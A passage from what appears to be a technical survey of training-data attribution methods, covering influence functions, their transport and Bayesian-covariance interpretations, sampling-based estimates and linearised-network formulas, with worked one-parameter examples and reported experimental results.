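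The quadratic does not determine r in flat directions, because moving samples along a valley of equal loss adds nothing to the bracket. The pseudoinverse gives the solution in which samples do not move in those directions. Kreer, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a singular Hessian by taking expectations over a distribution of parameters.

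### In what sense the map is optimal transport

Optimal transport usually means finding, among the maps that turn one distribution exactly into another, the one that moves the samples the least, typically by average squared distance. The map in Theorem 3 is instead the one that gives the best match among maps that stay close to the identity. Distance moved isn't part of the criterion, and the match may be poor.

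To see the difference, take two Gaussians with the same spread, centred at 3 and 2. Subtracting 1 from every sample turns the first into the second, and so does the reflection θ → 5 − θ. Under both maps, the KL divergence between the mapped distribution and the second Gaussian is zero, but the reflection moves the samples further on average, so it isn't the optimal transport map. The reflection is also outside the scope of Theorem 3, because it isn't a small change to each sample.

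If L is quadratic and the example's loss is linear, the two criteria agree exactly. Let L have Hessian H and minimum θ*, and let the example's loss have gradient g. Subtracting ε times the example's loss from L moves the minimum to θ* + ε × H⁻¹ × g and leaves the curvature unchanged. The two Boltzmann distributions are therefore Gaussians with the same covariance, H⁻¹/β, and different centres. The influence function gives the same response, H⁻¹ × g, at every θ, so its map shifts every sample by ε × H⁻¹ × g and turns one Gaussian exactly into the other.

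The shift also moves models by the smallest average squared distance of any such map. Any map between the distributions must move the mean by ε × H⁻¹ × g, and the average squared distance that models move can't be less than the squared distance between the means. The shift achieves this lower limit. None of this depends on β, so in the linear-quadratic case the influence function is the optimal transport map at every temperature.

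With the squared losses of the running example, the agreement holds only at the minimum. Removing the target 6 moves the centre from 3 to 2 and lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.75, which widens the Gaussian. The cheapest exact map is

θ → 2 + 1.155 × (θ − 3)

The influence function, evaluated separately at each θ, gives

θ → 2.25 + 1.25 × (θ − 3)

The error in the centre, 2.25 instead of 2, is the usual error of linear extrapolation. The error in the spread, however, remains even for small ε, because the correct widening is a factor of about 1 + ε/2, while the influence function widens by 1 + ε. Theorem 3 allows this because it fixes r only at the minima, and at low temperature few samples are far enough away for the excess widening to matter. The theorem therefore doesn't justify using influence functions to predict changes in spread around a single minimum. In the early-stopped example,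 the same factor of 1.25 was slightly too small because the spread there came from unfinished training.

### When removing an example breaks a tie

Mlodozeniec and colleagues discuss another difficulty for the map in an appendix remark, which arises when L has several global minima. These minima have equal loss, but if the removed example's loss differs between them, changing its weight breaks the tie. The low-temperature distribution then shifts towards the minima that now have the lowest loss. Small moves can adjust the position of each minimum but can't transfer samples from one to another.

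A double well makes this concrete. Let

L(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/8

This loss has two minima, at θ = 1 and θ = −1, each with curvature 1, and a barrier between them at θ = 0. Suppose the removed example has loss ½(θ − a)², with gradient θ − a.

If a = 0, the response is 1 at the right-hand minimum and −1 at the left-hand one, so the influence function predicts that both minima move outward by ε. The exact new positions are ±√(1 + 2ε), which are close to the prediction when ε is small. By symmetry, half the samples stay in each well, so the map gives the right distribution for small ε.

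If a = ½, the responses are 0.5 on the right and −1.5 on the left, which correctly describe how each minimum moves. But the example's loss is 0.125 on the right and 1.125 on the left, so subtracting ε times this loss makes the left-hand minimum about ε lower than the right-hand one. The left-hand minimum then has about exp(βε) times the probability mass of the right-hand one. With ε = 0.05, the left-hand share rises from 50% to about 88% when β = 40 and to about 99% when β = 100, whereas the influence map leaves it at 50%.

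This failure appears in the variance term of the KL expansion. Across the two minima, the example's loss has a variance of 0.25, which doesn't shrink at low temperature. Removing the example therefore leaves a mismatch of about β²ε²/8 that no fixed r can reduce. The influence function is still the best local map, but it describes the new distribution poorly. A smooth map could in principle move samples over the barrier, but so few samples lie there that r would have to grow roughly like exp(β/8), and the moves would no longer be small.

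Reweighting an example can't break some ties between parameter settings. Swapping two hidden units in a network, together with their weights, gives different parameters that compute the same function, so every example has the same loss at both settings. If a network can fit all its training data exactly under squared error, every example has zero loss at every global minimum. The best map then moves nothing, and the classical formula also predicts no change, which is correct for every ε below 1/N. At ε = 1/N, the example's loss drops out of the training objective, and parameters that fit only the other examples suddenly become global minima too, a jump that the theorem can't describe.

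### Does training sample a Boltzmann distribution?

One objection to Theorem 3 is that gradient descent doesn't draw models from a Boltzmann distribution over global minima. It moves downhill from its starting point, so the share of runs that reach each minimum depends on where the runs start. Adding Gaussian noise of the right size to every step would eventually produce a Boltzmann distribution, but at low temperature the time needed to cross barriers between minima grows exponentially with β. The noise from random batches varies with the parameters and the data, and generally produces a different distribution.

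The low-temperature distribution may also lack the variation that made a distributional account attractive. If weight decay leaves only one global minimum, apart from copies with hidden units swapped, every sample computes the same function as the temperature approaches zero. Real training runs produce different functions, and in the small CIFAR-10 classifier that Vary and colleagues tested, changing the seed typically mattered more than changing the training subset.

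These objections are less damaging than they seem, because the best r at a minimum doesn't depend on the minimum's probability. The bracket in the KL expansion can be solved separately at each point, so weighting the points differently doesn't change the solutions. The argument does depend on runs ending near minima, and on the example's removal not sending many runs to a different minimum.

Breaking the tie changes the results of gradient descent much less than it changes the Boltzmann distribution. In the same double well, with a = ½, ε = 0.05 and starting points drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, removing the example moves the barrier from 0 to about 0.045. Only the 1.8% of runs that start between these two points switch wells. For the other 98%, the influence function predicts the change in θ to within about 0.005.

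The 1.8% of runs that switch each move by about −2.1, while the others move by a few hundredths. The mean of θ therefore changes by −0.061, but the influence function predicts −0.025. Shrinking ε doesn't reduce the relative error, because the number of switching runs and the size of the ordinary moves both shrink in proportion to ε. So the formula can be nearly right for almost every run and still miss more than half of the change in the mean. A large error in a single leave-one-out test could come from a switched run rather than an inaccurate derivative, which is one reason some researchers consider such tests noisy rather than broken.

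How often real networks switch in this way is an empirical question, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues provide some evidence from a small network trained on UCI Concrete. They removed part of the dataset, retrained many times, and compared the results with predictions from unrolled differentiation. The retrained models were closer to the predicted ones than to the original ones, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance. This shows that the predictions are better than assuming no change, which is a weak baseline, and the test used the unrolled response, not the influence function. Their convergence theorem also supports the formula without relying on Boltzmann distributions.

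### Transport over the data instead of the models

Transport has a second use in this field that is easy to confuse with Theorem 3. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) applies it to the training data, and tries to give an interval that contains every value an influence score could take if the training distribution were slightly different.

They measure the difference between datasets with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that the mass of one distribution must travel to form the other. For a chosen radius ρ, the interval runs from the smallest to the largest influence over all training distributions within distance ρ of the actual one. Their main formula is

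interval = influence ± ρ × L_S + an error of order ρ²

L_S is the steepest slope of a sensitivity kernel S(z), meaning the largest change in S per unit of distance between data points. S(z) is the rate at which the influence score changes when a little of the training mass moves onto a point z. It includes the change in the Hessian from reweighting the data and the changes in the gradients of the training example and the query as the parameters move. Moving mass an average distance of ρ changes the average of S by at most ρ × L_S, and a theorem of Kantorovich shows that this limit is the best possible.

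In the one-parameter model, take the target 6 and the query 5. Before dividing by N, the influence score is (−2) × (−3) = 6. The kernel has slope 5, so the interval is 6 ± 5ρ, or 5.5 to 6.5 when ρ = 0.1. The true extremes, 5.51 and 6.51, occur when every target moves by 0.1 in the same direction, so the formula is accurate to within 0.01.

Li and colleagues also claim that the interval covers leave-one-out influence once ρ is at least the diameter of the data divided by n, the number of examples. Their lemma shows only that the dataset without one example lies within this radius. So the interval covers, to first order, the influence formula evaluated on the smaller dataset, which isn't the same as the result of retraining. In the one-parameter model, the required radius is 5/4 and the interval becomes −0.25 to 12.25. This interval contains both quantities, but it includes zero, so it doesn't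 show whether the example is helpful. With thousands of examples, the interval would be much narrower.

The kernel also leaves out how the Hessian changes when the parameters move, which it generally does even if the weights on the data stay fixed. This change involves third derivatives of the loss. It is zero for squared error in a linear model but not for logistic regression, so the formula's error for logistic regression is of order ρ rather than ρ².

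### Changing the metric for deep networks

For deep networks, Li and colleagues switch from influence functions to TRAK, the attribution method of Park and colleagues. TRAK treats the trained network as linear in its parameters. Its score, in the form Li and colleagues use, is

φ(query)ᵀ × Q⁻¹ × φ(example)

where φ is a vector of gradients and Q is the average of φ × φᵀ over the training data, plus a small damping constant. Dividing by Q makes the score very sensitive to directions in which the training data barely vary. In the features they studied, the largest eigenvalue of Q was about 271,000 times the smallest, and bounds based on ordinary distance were too wide to be useful.

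Their solution is to measure the distance between two examples as

d(z, z′) = √[(φ(z) − φ(z′))ᵀ × Q⁻¹ × (φ(z) − φ(z′))]

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which statisticians use to count a difference relative to how much the data vary in that direction. In place of L_S, the interval then uses the bound

2 × √SI(query) × √SI(example) × R

where SI(z) = φ(z)ᵀ × Q⁻¹ × φ(z) is the self-influence of z, and R is the largest √SI in the training data. Apart from damping and a factor of n, SI is the leverage from the classical account.

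On CIFAR-10, the new metric reduced the sensitivity constant from 77.1 million to 1.01 million, a factor of 76. Li and colleagues call a ranking certified when the intervals of the scores being compared don't overlap. They certified 68.7% of ranking pairs with the new metric and none with ordinary distance.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two metrics allow different changes to the data. In a direction where Q has eigenvalue 0.0001, an ordinary distance of 0.01 counts as a distance of 1 in the new metric, so the same radius permits changes only one hundredth as large. Much of the improvement therefore comes from excluding changes that would have altered the ranking. Excluding them may be reasonable if real datasets rarely change in those directions, but the experiment doesn't test whether they do.

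The theory predicts that the constant should fall roughly in proportion to the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, or by a factor of about 500 here. The measured factor was 76 on the full dataset and 3,015 in another experiment with 5,000 images, although the eigenvalue ratios were similar. Li and colleagues retrained only the last linear layer, with 5,130 parameters, of a ResNet-18 already trained on other images. This problem is convex because the features are fixed, so the certificates don't cover the possibility that a deep network reaches a different minimum.

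Self-influence did well at finding wrong labels. After Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the top 20% of examples by self-influence contained 94.1% of the corrupted ones. A randomly chosen corrupted example scored above a randomly chosen clean one 97% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the instability of mislabelled points. But their implementation uses gradients of the loss as φ, so sorting by loss might have worked just as well, as in the PBRF test on mislabelled digits. Removing the examples with the highest attribution scores didn't consistently lower test accuracy on CIFAR-10, though on MNIST it raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as random removal.

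## Influence as a covariance over nearby models

Theorem 3 of Mlodozeniec and colleagues starts from a Boltzmann distribution of models and gives the best small move for each sampled model when one training example loses weight. To find only how the average of a measurement changes, we don't need to move the samples. The rate of change is proportional to the covariance, over the original distribution, between the measurement and the example's loss. This quantity is the Bayesian influence function, and computing it doesn't require a Hessian.

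### From a weight to a covariance

Give each example i a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1, and let the probability of the parameters θ be

p(θ) ∝ exp(−β × (1/N) × Σᵢ wᵢ × ℓᵢ(θ))

The mean of a measurement m over this distribution is a ratio of two integrals. The numerator contains m times the exponential, and the denominator contains the exponential alone. Differentiating with respect to wₖ multiplies each integrand by −(β/N) × ℓₖ. By the quotient rule, the derivative is

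−(β/N) × [E(m × ℓₖ) − E(m) × E(ℓₖ)] = −(β/N) × Cov(m, ℓₖ)

Removing example k lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the mean of m is

(β/N) × Cov(m, ℓₖ)

The product β × Cov(m, ℓₖ) replaces ∇m · r in the classical formula. Kreer and colleagues define the function for added weight, so theirs has a minus sign.

In the one-parameter model, the Boltzmann distribution is a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1/β. With u = θ − 3, the loss for the target 6 is ½u² − 3u + 4.5, and its covariance with θ is −3/β. Multiplying this covariance by β gives −3 at every temperature, which is the classical response.

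For the query with target 5, the loss is ½u² − 2u + 2. The linear parts of the two losses contribute 6/β to the covariance, and the quadratic parts contribute 1/(2β²). Multiplying by β and dividing by N = 4 gives a predicted rise of

1.5 + 1/(8β)

The first term is the classical prediction. The second appears because removing a target lowers the curvature, which spreads the models out and raises their average loss. The covariance is still a linear approximation to a full removal, which raises the mean query loss by exactly 2.5 + 1/(6β).

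### Fluctuations and responses

Physicists use the same identity to predict how a material responds to a weak disturbance. The magnetisation of a sample fluctuates slightly even with no external field, and the size of these fluctuations determines how far the magnetisation will shift in a weak field. The shift per unit of field is called the susceptibility. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) develops the parallel for neural networks, with the distribution of parameters as the physical system and a change in the data as the field.

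A particle in a bowl shows why this works. If the bowl has curvature h, heat makes the particle's position fluctuate with variance 1/(βh). A constant force g shifts its average position by g/h, which is β × variance × g. Low curvature allows both large fluctuations and a large response to a push, so we can predict the response from the fluctuations. In a network, the covariance of the parameters near a well-curved minimum is about H⁻¹/β, so we can estimate the effect of H⁻¹ by sampling the parameters instead of inverting H.

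We can also treat the sampled models as fixed and change only their probabilities. Lowering the weight of example k makes models with above-average loss on it more probable. If those models also tend to have a high loss on the query, the average query loss rises.

### The same derivative as a flow of models

The covariance is also consistent with the transport maps of the previous section. Suppose each sample moves by ε × v(θ), where v is a velocity field that carries the old distribution to the new one, to first order in ε. Moving a sample changes its measurement by ε × ∇m · v, so

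E(∇m · v) = β × Cov(m, ℓₖ)

This holds for every field that carries the distribution correctly. In two dimensions, for example, adding a rotation around the centre of a round Gaussian changes each sample's path but not the distribution, so the average is the same.

In the one-parameter model, the correct field for removing the target 6 is v = −3 + u/2. Averaging (u − 2) × v gives 6 + 1/(2β), which matches the covariance. The influence function evaluated at each θ gives the field u − 3, for which the same average is 6 + 1/β. The temperature correction is twice the correct size because this field spreads the samples too fast. The two averages agree as β goes to infinity, as Theorem 3 requires.

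### Models whose Hessian has no inverse

Statisticians call a model singular when nearby parameters can give identical predictions, as they can in neural networks. The covariance exists for such models because deriving it doesn't require dividing by a curvature. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) proves the corresponding identity for changes in temperature and shows that it requires only finite averages.

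The covariance can also be computed for the loss ¼θ⁴, where the implicit function theorem failed. Let the removed example's loss have slope g at the minimum. Under a Boltzmann distribution, the variance of θ is about 0.68/√β, so the response is about 0.68 × g × √β, which is 6.8g at β = 100 and 68g at β = 10,000. The response is finite at every positive temperature but grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. So the covariance gives a definite answer in singular models, but the answer can depend strongly on β.

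### Earlier forms of the idea

Statisticians knew this derivative before anyone applied it to deep networks. Wang, Donoway and Murfet credit Gustafson (1996), who called it local case sensitivity, and Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2018), who treated it as a case of a general rule relating changes in a Bayesian posterior to covariances. A Bayesian posterior is a distribution over parameters given the data. The Boltzmann distribution is a Bayesian posterior when the losses are negative log-probabilities and β = N. Giordano and Broderick later used the same covariances in a Bayesian version of the infinitesimal jackknife.

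Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, used another Bayesian approach. A posterior is proportional to the prior times one factor for each example, so removing an example means dividing by its factor. If the posterior and the factor are both Gaussian, we can do this by subtracting the factor's precision (one over the variance) from the posterior's, and doing the same for precision times mean. In the one-parameter model with β = 4, the posterior's precision is 4 and its precision times mean is 12. The target 6 contributes 1 and 6 to these, so removing it leaves 3 and 6. The new mean is 6/3 = 2, which is exactly what retraining gives.

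A deep network's posterior isn't Gaussian, so Nickl and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian and estimate each example's factor from its average gradient and curvature. For a small change in an example's weight, the predicted shift in the mean is the Gaussian's covariance matrix times the average gradient of the example's loss. By Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussians, this equals the covariance between θ and that loss. If we also replace the average gradient with the gradient at the trained parameters, we get the classical influence function.

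When an example is removed, the predicted change in the output on that example is its prediction error times the variance of the prediction. By this equation, the examples that matter most are those for which the product is largest in magnitude. In the one-parameter model, the error on the target 6 is −3. The variance is ¼ with all the data, which gives the classical estimate of −0.75, and ⅓ without that target, which gives the true change of −1.

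Nickl and colleagues trained networks on three datasets and compared the predicted and actual effects of removing a single example on the network's prediction for that example. The estimates ranked the examples in roughly the right order. However, removing an example usually has a much larger and more easily detected effect on the prediction for that example than on the prediction for another input.

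### Sampling near the trained model

Computing the covariance over all possible parameters is impractical for a large network, and the result could be misleading. In the double well of the previous section with a = ½, removing the example makes the left-hand minimum lower than the right-hand one. At β = 40, β × Cov(θ, ℓₖ) is about −19, mostly because probability shifts from one well to the other. With ε = 0.05, this predicts a change of about −0.94 in the mean of θ. Repeating gradient descent from random starting points changed the mean by only −0.061.

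Kreer and colleagues therefore restrict the distribution to the neighbourhood of the trained parameters θ*. They add a Gaussian pull of strength γ:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−β × L(θ) − (γ/2) × ‖θ − θ*‖²)

The pull also keeps the distribution's total mass finite when the loss has a flat valley of infinite length, as in the two-parameter model that outputs a + b. In that model, each parameter's response to removing the target 6 is −3/(2 + γ/β), which approaches −1.5 as the pull weakens.

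They draw samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from θ*, each step is

θ ← θ − (η/2) × [β × ∇L_B(θ) + γ × (θ − θ*)] + noise

where L_B is the average loss on a random batch and the noise is Gaussian with variance η. After each step, they run the network on the training and query examples and record every loss. The covariance of two recorded series estimates the influence of one example on the other. All pairs share the same samples, so a single run gives the full table of influences. In a language model it also gives the influence of every token (a word or part of a word) on every other token.

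To relate this to the classical formula, Kreer and colleagues approximate the distribution near a well-curved minimum with a Gaussian and expand both losses around θ*. In the notation used here, without the pull, the result is

β × Cov(m, ℓₖ) ≈ ∇m · H⁻¹ × ∇ℓₖ + (1/(2β)) × tr(M × H⁻¹ × Hₖ × H⁻¹) + …

where M and Hₖ are the Hessians of the measurement and the example's loss, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the classical influence. In the one-parameter model every Hessian is 1, so the second term is 1/(2β), as we found directly. For other losses, third and fourth derivatives contribute terms of the same order in 1/β, and the Gaussian approximation leaves some of them out. With the pull, H becomes H + (γ/β) × I, so the leading term is the damped influence function.

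### Comparisons with EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues compared their covariance method with influence functions computed by EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation that SOURCE also uses. They retrained a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10, and repeated the experiment five times. The two methods had similar linear datamodeling scores (LDS). The covariance scored slightly higher when the subsets were drawn from a small pool of images. EK-FAC scored slightly higher with a large pool, but that difference was within the margin of error. Both beat TRAK and GradSim, the plain dot product of two gradients. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the covariance method.

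Several details make the result less decisive. Scores varied substantially between repeats, and the covariance, EK-FAC and GradSim tended to do well or badly together. The attribution model trained for eight epochs, but the retrained models for only one. Kreer and colleagues' LDS formula, as written, ranks queries within each retrained model, whereas the usual LDS ranks retrained models for each query, so their values may not be comparable with other papers'.

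The covariance did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 100 random halves of the data.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The 0.110 result was the best from a wide search over sampling settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling methods and expect better samplers to close it.

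The covariance method's main advantage so far is speed on large models with few queries. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, Kreer and colleagues found that it took about a hundredth of EK-FAC's time on the largest Pythia models they tested, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters. EK-FAC spends most of its time on an initial fit, whose results take up 41 GiB on disk for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. After that fit, additional queries take relatively little compute, whereas the covariance method must run the network on every new query at each sample. They didn't retrain models of this size, so they compared the methods' computational demands but not their accuracy.

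The two methods can also disagree about the sign of an influence. For a photograph of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful according to the covariance but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail, because oranges may help a network recognise fruit but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. They didn't test this by retraining without the oranges.

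### Damping and sampling noise

Sampling still requires choosing a damping constant. The ratio γ/β has the same effect as λ, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose β or γ.

The settings in the experiments imply very heavy damping. The CIFAR-10 test used β = 200 and γ = 10,000, so γ/β was 50, compared with damping of 10⁻⁸ in the EK-FAC calculation. The ordinary Bayesian posterior for the 47,500 training images would have β = 47,500. When damping is much larger than the curvatures, the classical formula is nearly proportional to GradSim. In the Pythia test γ/β was 62.5, yet the covariance scored only about half as well as GradSim. This suggests that sampling noise caused much of the shortfall, although restricting the sampler to the attention weights may also have contributed.

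The ResNet test used four chains of 100 samples. Even if all 400 samples were independent, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.05, and successive samples in a chain aren't independent. Correlations much smaller than 0.05 would be hard to detect individually, and most single examples in a large dataset probably have weak influence. More samples would reduce this error, but they wouldn't fix a sampler that fails to explore the distribution. Kreer and colleagues note that the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD may not hold for singular models.

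The pull also depends on how the network is parameterized. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can leave the outputs unchanged, but it changes which other networks count as nearby. Plummer shows that if the pull didn't depend on the parameterization, any measurement based only on predictions would respond the same way before and after the rescaling.

Kreer and colleagues list as an advantage that the covariance can be used to analyse a model at any point in training, but it may not describe the chosen checkpoint closely. Suppose the one-parameter model stops at θ = 2.5 and γ/β = 0.1. The samples then centre on 2.95, because the loss draws them towards its minimum at 3. The predicted change from removing the target 6 is −0.69, compared with −0.80 from the linearised PBRF, which uses the gradient at 2.5. A stronger pull towards 2.5 would keep the samples near it but add more damping. *From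 Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies the method at several checkpoints and treats each score as local to its checkpoint, since the distribution changes between them.

### From nearby models to retrained ones

Even with perfect posterior samples, the covariance gives only a derivative, so its predictions can be inaccurate when a data point is removed completely. Whitehill (2026), in *Mapping data sensitivities in global QCD analysis with linear response and influence functions*, tested this on a small physics problem, estimating how momentum is shared among the quarks in a proton. The fit had six parameters and 24 simulated measurements, so 10,000 independent posterior samples were easy to obtain. The covariances matched the changes caused by slightly reweighting single data points. When Whitehill removed points completely and refitted the model, some changes differed strongly from the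 predictions, especially for one of the parameters. This isn't surprising with so little data, since the average leverage is at most about 6/24, the same as in the one-parameter model.

Retraining a deep network may also produce a model that isn't nearby. A local covariance can't represent runs that switch to another minimum, as some do in the double well. Kreer and colleagues expect good retraining scores if stochastic gradient training approximates Bayesian inference, but the covariance identity doesn't prove that it does. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) likewise distinguishes responses under a local posterior from what a network does when training continues.

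An example can have a high covariance with another even if the network never trained on it. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) computed covariances between pairs of ImageNet validation images and found that they reflected the objects' categories. They interpret these covariances as functional coupling, meaning that two inputs depend on the same features of the parameters, and distinguish this from provenance, meaning which training data produced a behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses the same property to detect hidden backdoors by comparing test inputs with a small trusted set, without access to the training data. Success at such tasks shows that the covariances contain information about the model, but not that they predict the effect of removing data.

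Wang, Donoway and Murfet provide more direct evidence. They trained a reward model, which scores an AI assistant's answers, from the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2, and it favoured long and heavily formatted answers. They measured the covariance between the loss on each of 74,508 training pairs and the losses on three parts of a benchmark. The correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one in the Easy part, and shorter or less formatted in the Hard part. They then used the covariances to reweight the training pairs, aiming to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model.

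Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on the Hard part rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and accuracy on the Easy part fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, both as intended. Reweighting pairs by length worked far worse. The same weights also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, so they probably reflect a property of the data and not only the neighbourhood of one trained model.

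The experiment tested the direction of a large combined change, but not its predicted size or the effect of any single example. Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried several settings to choose the target and the strength of the reweighting. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Each retraining run started from the same pretrained language model, which may have kept the new models closer to the original than training from random parameters would have.

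## Influence as the response of a linearised network

Sampling is one way to explore the models near a trained network. Another, which takes less computation, is to replace the network with its linearisation, a linear model that has the same outputs and gradients at the trained parameters. Statisticians understand influence functions well for linear models, so on this account the estimates work to the extent that a trained network behaves like its linearisation.

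### Three factors

For a network with a single output f(x; θ), the tangent at the trained parameters θ* is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + φ(x) · (θ − θ*)

Here φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, taken at θ*. The tangent treats the entries of φ(x) as fixed features of the input, much as an ordinary regression treats a patient's age or weight. Researchers call them Jacobian features. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the dot product of two inputs' features:

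K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

A large positive value means that a gradient step that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other.

For the tangent, the Gauss–Newton Hessian G is the exact Hessian, and the chain rule splits the damped influence formula into a product. Removing example k changes a measurement on the query q by about

(1/N) × m′ × [φ(q)ᵀ × (G + λI)⁻¹ × φ(xₖ)] × ℓ′ₖ

The slope m′ is the effect of the query's output on the measurement. The bracket measures how strongly the query and the training example interact. The last factor, ℓ′ₖ, is the slope of the example's loss with respect to its own output, which for squared error is the residual, the prediction minus the target. In the one-parameter model every feature is 1, so the bracket is 1. For the training example with target 6 and the query with target 5, the three factors are −2, 1 and −3, and the predicted rise is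 ¼ × 6 = 1.5, as before.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, derive the same kind of product for several attribution methods and show that the assumed training process determines the middle factor. A single gradient step gives the plain kernel, while full re-optimisation puts the inverse Hessian between the two sets of features. They compared the two on a logistic regression for FashionMNIST, where they could compute both accurately, and found that the rankings of training examples were nearly uncorrelated. Similarity under the plain kernel is therefore a poor substitute for the full formula, even in a convex model.

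For squared error, the middle factor divided by N also equals entry k of

K(q, X) × (K + NλI)⁻¹

where K(q, X) lists the kernel values between the query and every training example, and K is the N × N table of values among the training examples. The inverse discounts an example that resembles many others. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) uses the trained kernel on its own, without the labels, to map which materials could affect each other's predictions. Such a map leaves out the residuals, so it can't show how much each material did affect a prediction.

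### Changing a label instead of a weight

The middle factor also has a direct meaning. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, differentiate a model's predictions with respect to its training labels. Let A(q, k) be the rate at which the refitted model's prediction on q changes as the target of example k changes. In the one-parameter model, raising any target by 1 raises the mean by ¼, so A = ¼ for all four. Their theorem, with signs following removal, is that the influence function's predicted change in the output on q is

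A(q, k) × (f(xₖ) − yₖ)

For the target 6 this is ¼ × (3 − 6) = −0.75.

The proof differentiates the condition that the training gradient is zero, once with respect to an example's weight and once with respect to its target. Both changes shift the gradient along φ(xₖ), so after multiplication by the inverse Hessian, the resulting parameter changes differ only by a scalar factor. For squared error, logistic loss and Poisson loss, that factor is the residual. To first order, removing an example therefore has the same effect as changing its target to the model's current prediction. In the running example, changing the target 6 to 3 gives the targets 1, 2, 3 and 3, whose mean of 2.25 equals the influence function's estimate.

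The theorem requires a point where the training gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible. The loss on each example must depend on one output and one target, and its slope with respect to the output must change when the target changes. Absolute error fails the last condition almost everywhere. For classifiers with several classes, the single product becomes a sum with one residual per class. The network need not be linear. The identity still holds if the same matrix replaces the Hessian on both sides, and using G + λI gives the response of the linearised network.

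Geertsema and Geertsema tested A on networks with one hidden layer. They changed one training label at a time, refitted the network from its trained parameters, and recorded how each prediction moved. For each prediction, R² is 1 minus the mean squared error of the predicted shifts divided by the variance of the actual shifts, across the random label changes. A perfect method scores 1, and always guessing the average shift scores 0. The table shows the median over predictions, averaged over five seeds. (MAGIC Gamma is a set of telescope signals, unrelated to the attribution method MAGIC.)

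| Data and training examples | A, exact Hessian | A, Gauss–Newton | Influence, exact Hessian | Influence, Gauss–Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1, 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.928 | −0.416 | −0.489 |
| MAGIC Gamma, 14,265 | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.203 | −0.213 |
| HIGGS, 1,000,000 | 0.991 | 0.956 | −0.208 | −0.190 |
| MNIST, 2,000 | 0.924 | 0.739 | −0.203 | – |

Both methods had to predict the effect of changing a label, but influence functions predict the effect of changing an example's weight. The one-parameter model shows that this mismatch alone can produce negative scores. Suppose we move a randomly chosen target up or down by 1. The mean moves by 0.25 in the same direction as the target, so A has an R² of exactly 1. Influence multiplies each 0.25 by the target's residual, which overstates the shift for 6, gives zero for 3 and has the wrong sign for 1 and 2. Its R² is −3.5, even though the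 model is linear and the formula is the correct derivative for weights.

Influence also scores below zero with the exact Hessian, so the Gauss–Newton Hessian isn't the cause either. The residuals in a well-fitted model have mixed signs, so multiplying by them destroys the correlation with the true shifts. A has no residual factor, and it stays accurate because the Gauss–Newton Hessian omits only the residual-weighted curvature of the outputs, which was fairly small in the three networks trained on tabular data. Omitting it reduced accuracy more on MNIST. The high scores in the Gauss–Newton column are good evidence that the tangent predicts small changes to a finished small network, but they don't show whether it predicts the effects of removal or training from scratch.

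### Examples that the network already fits

The residual factor makes influence scores small for examples that the network fits well. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the residual for that label has a magnitude of only 0.01. Poorly fitted examples therefore tend to rank highest, which helps explain why self-influence finds mislabelled examples. TracIn includes the residual at each saved checkpoint, so it can still give a high score to an example that the network fitted late in training.

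The residual factor also makes all the scores zero under squared error when a network interpolates its data, that is, fits every target exactly. Geertsema and Geertsema show this in kernel ridge regression, which fits a linear model in a kernel's features with a penalty on large weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the influence of every example goes to zero while A stays finite. The zeros are correct derivatives, because slightly reducing the weight on a target the model already matches doesn't change the fit, but they are not the effects of removing the examples.

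In a linear model with squared error, we can get the exact effect of removal by changing one term:

A(q, k) × (f₋ₖ(xₖ) − yₖ)

Here f₋ₖ(xₖ) is the prediction on example k by a model trained without it. In the running example this prediction is 2, so the change is ¼ × (2 − 6) = −1, which matches retraining. Unlike the leverage correction, this formula still works when the model interpolates, as long as the kernel matrix is invertible, because its N × N inverse is enough to calculate f₋ₖ(xₖ).

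In the earlier case of a parameter that depends on a single example with target 6, the unrolled derivative predicted a change of only −0.17. The kernel formula, applied to the fully trained model, correctly gives −6, because A = 1 and the prediction without the example is 0. In a truly linear network, exact fitting is therefore an obstacle to using the derivative, but the kernel formula can still predict the effect of removing an example.

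### Very wide networks

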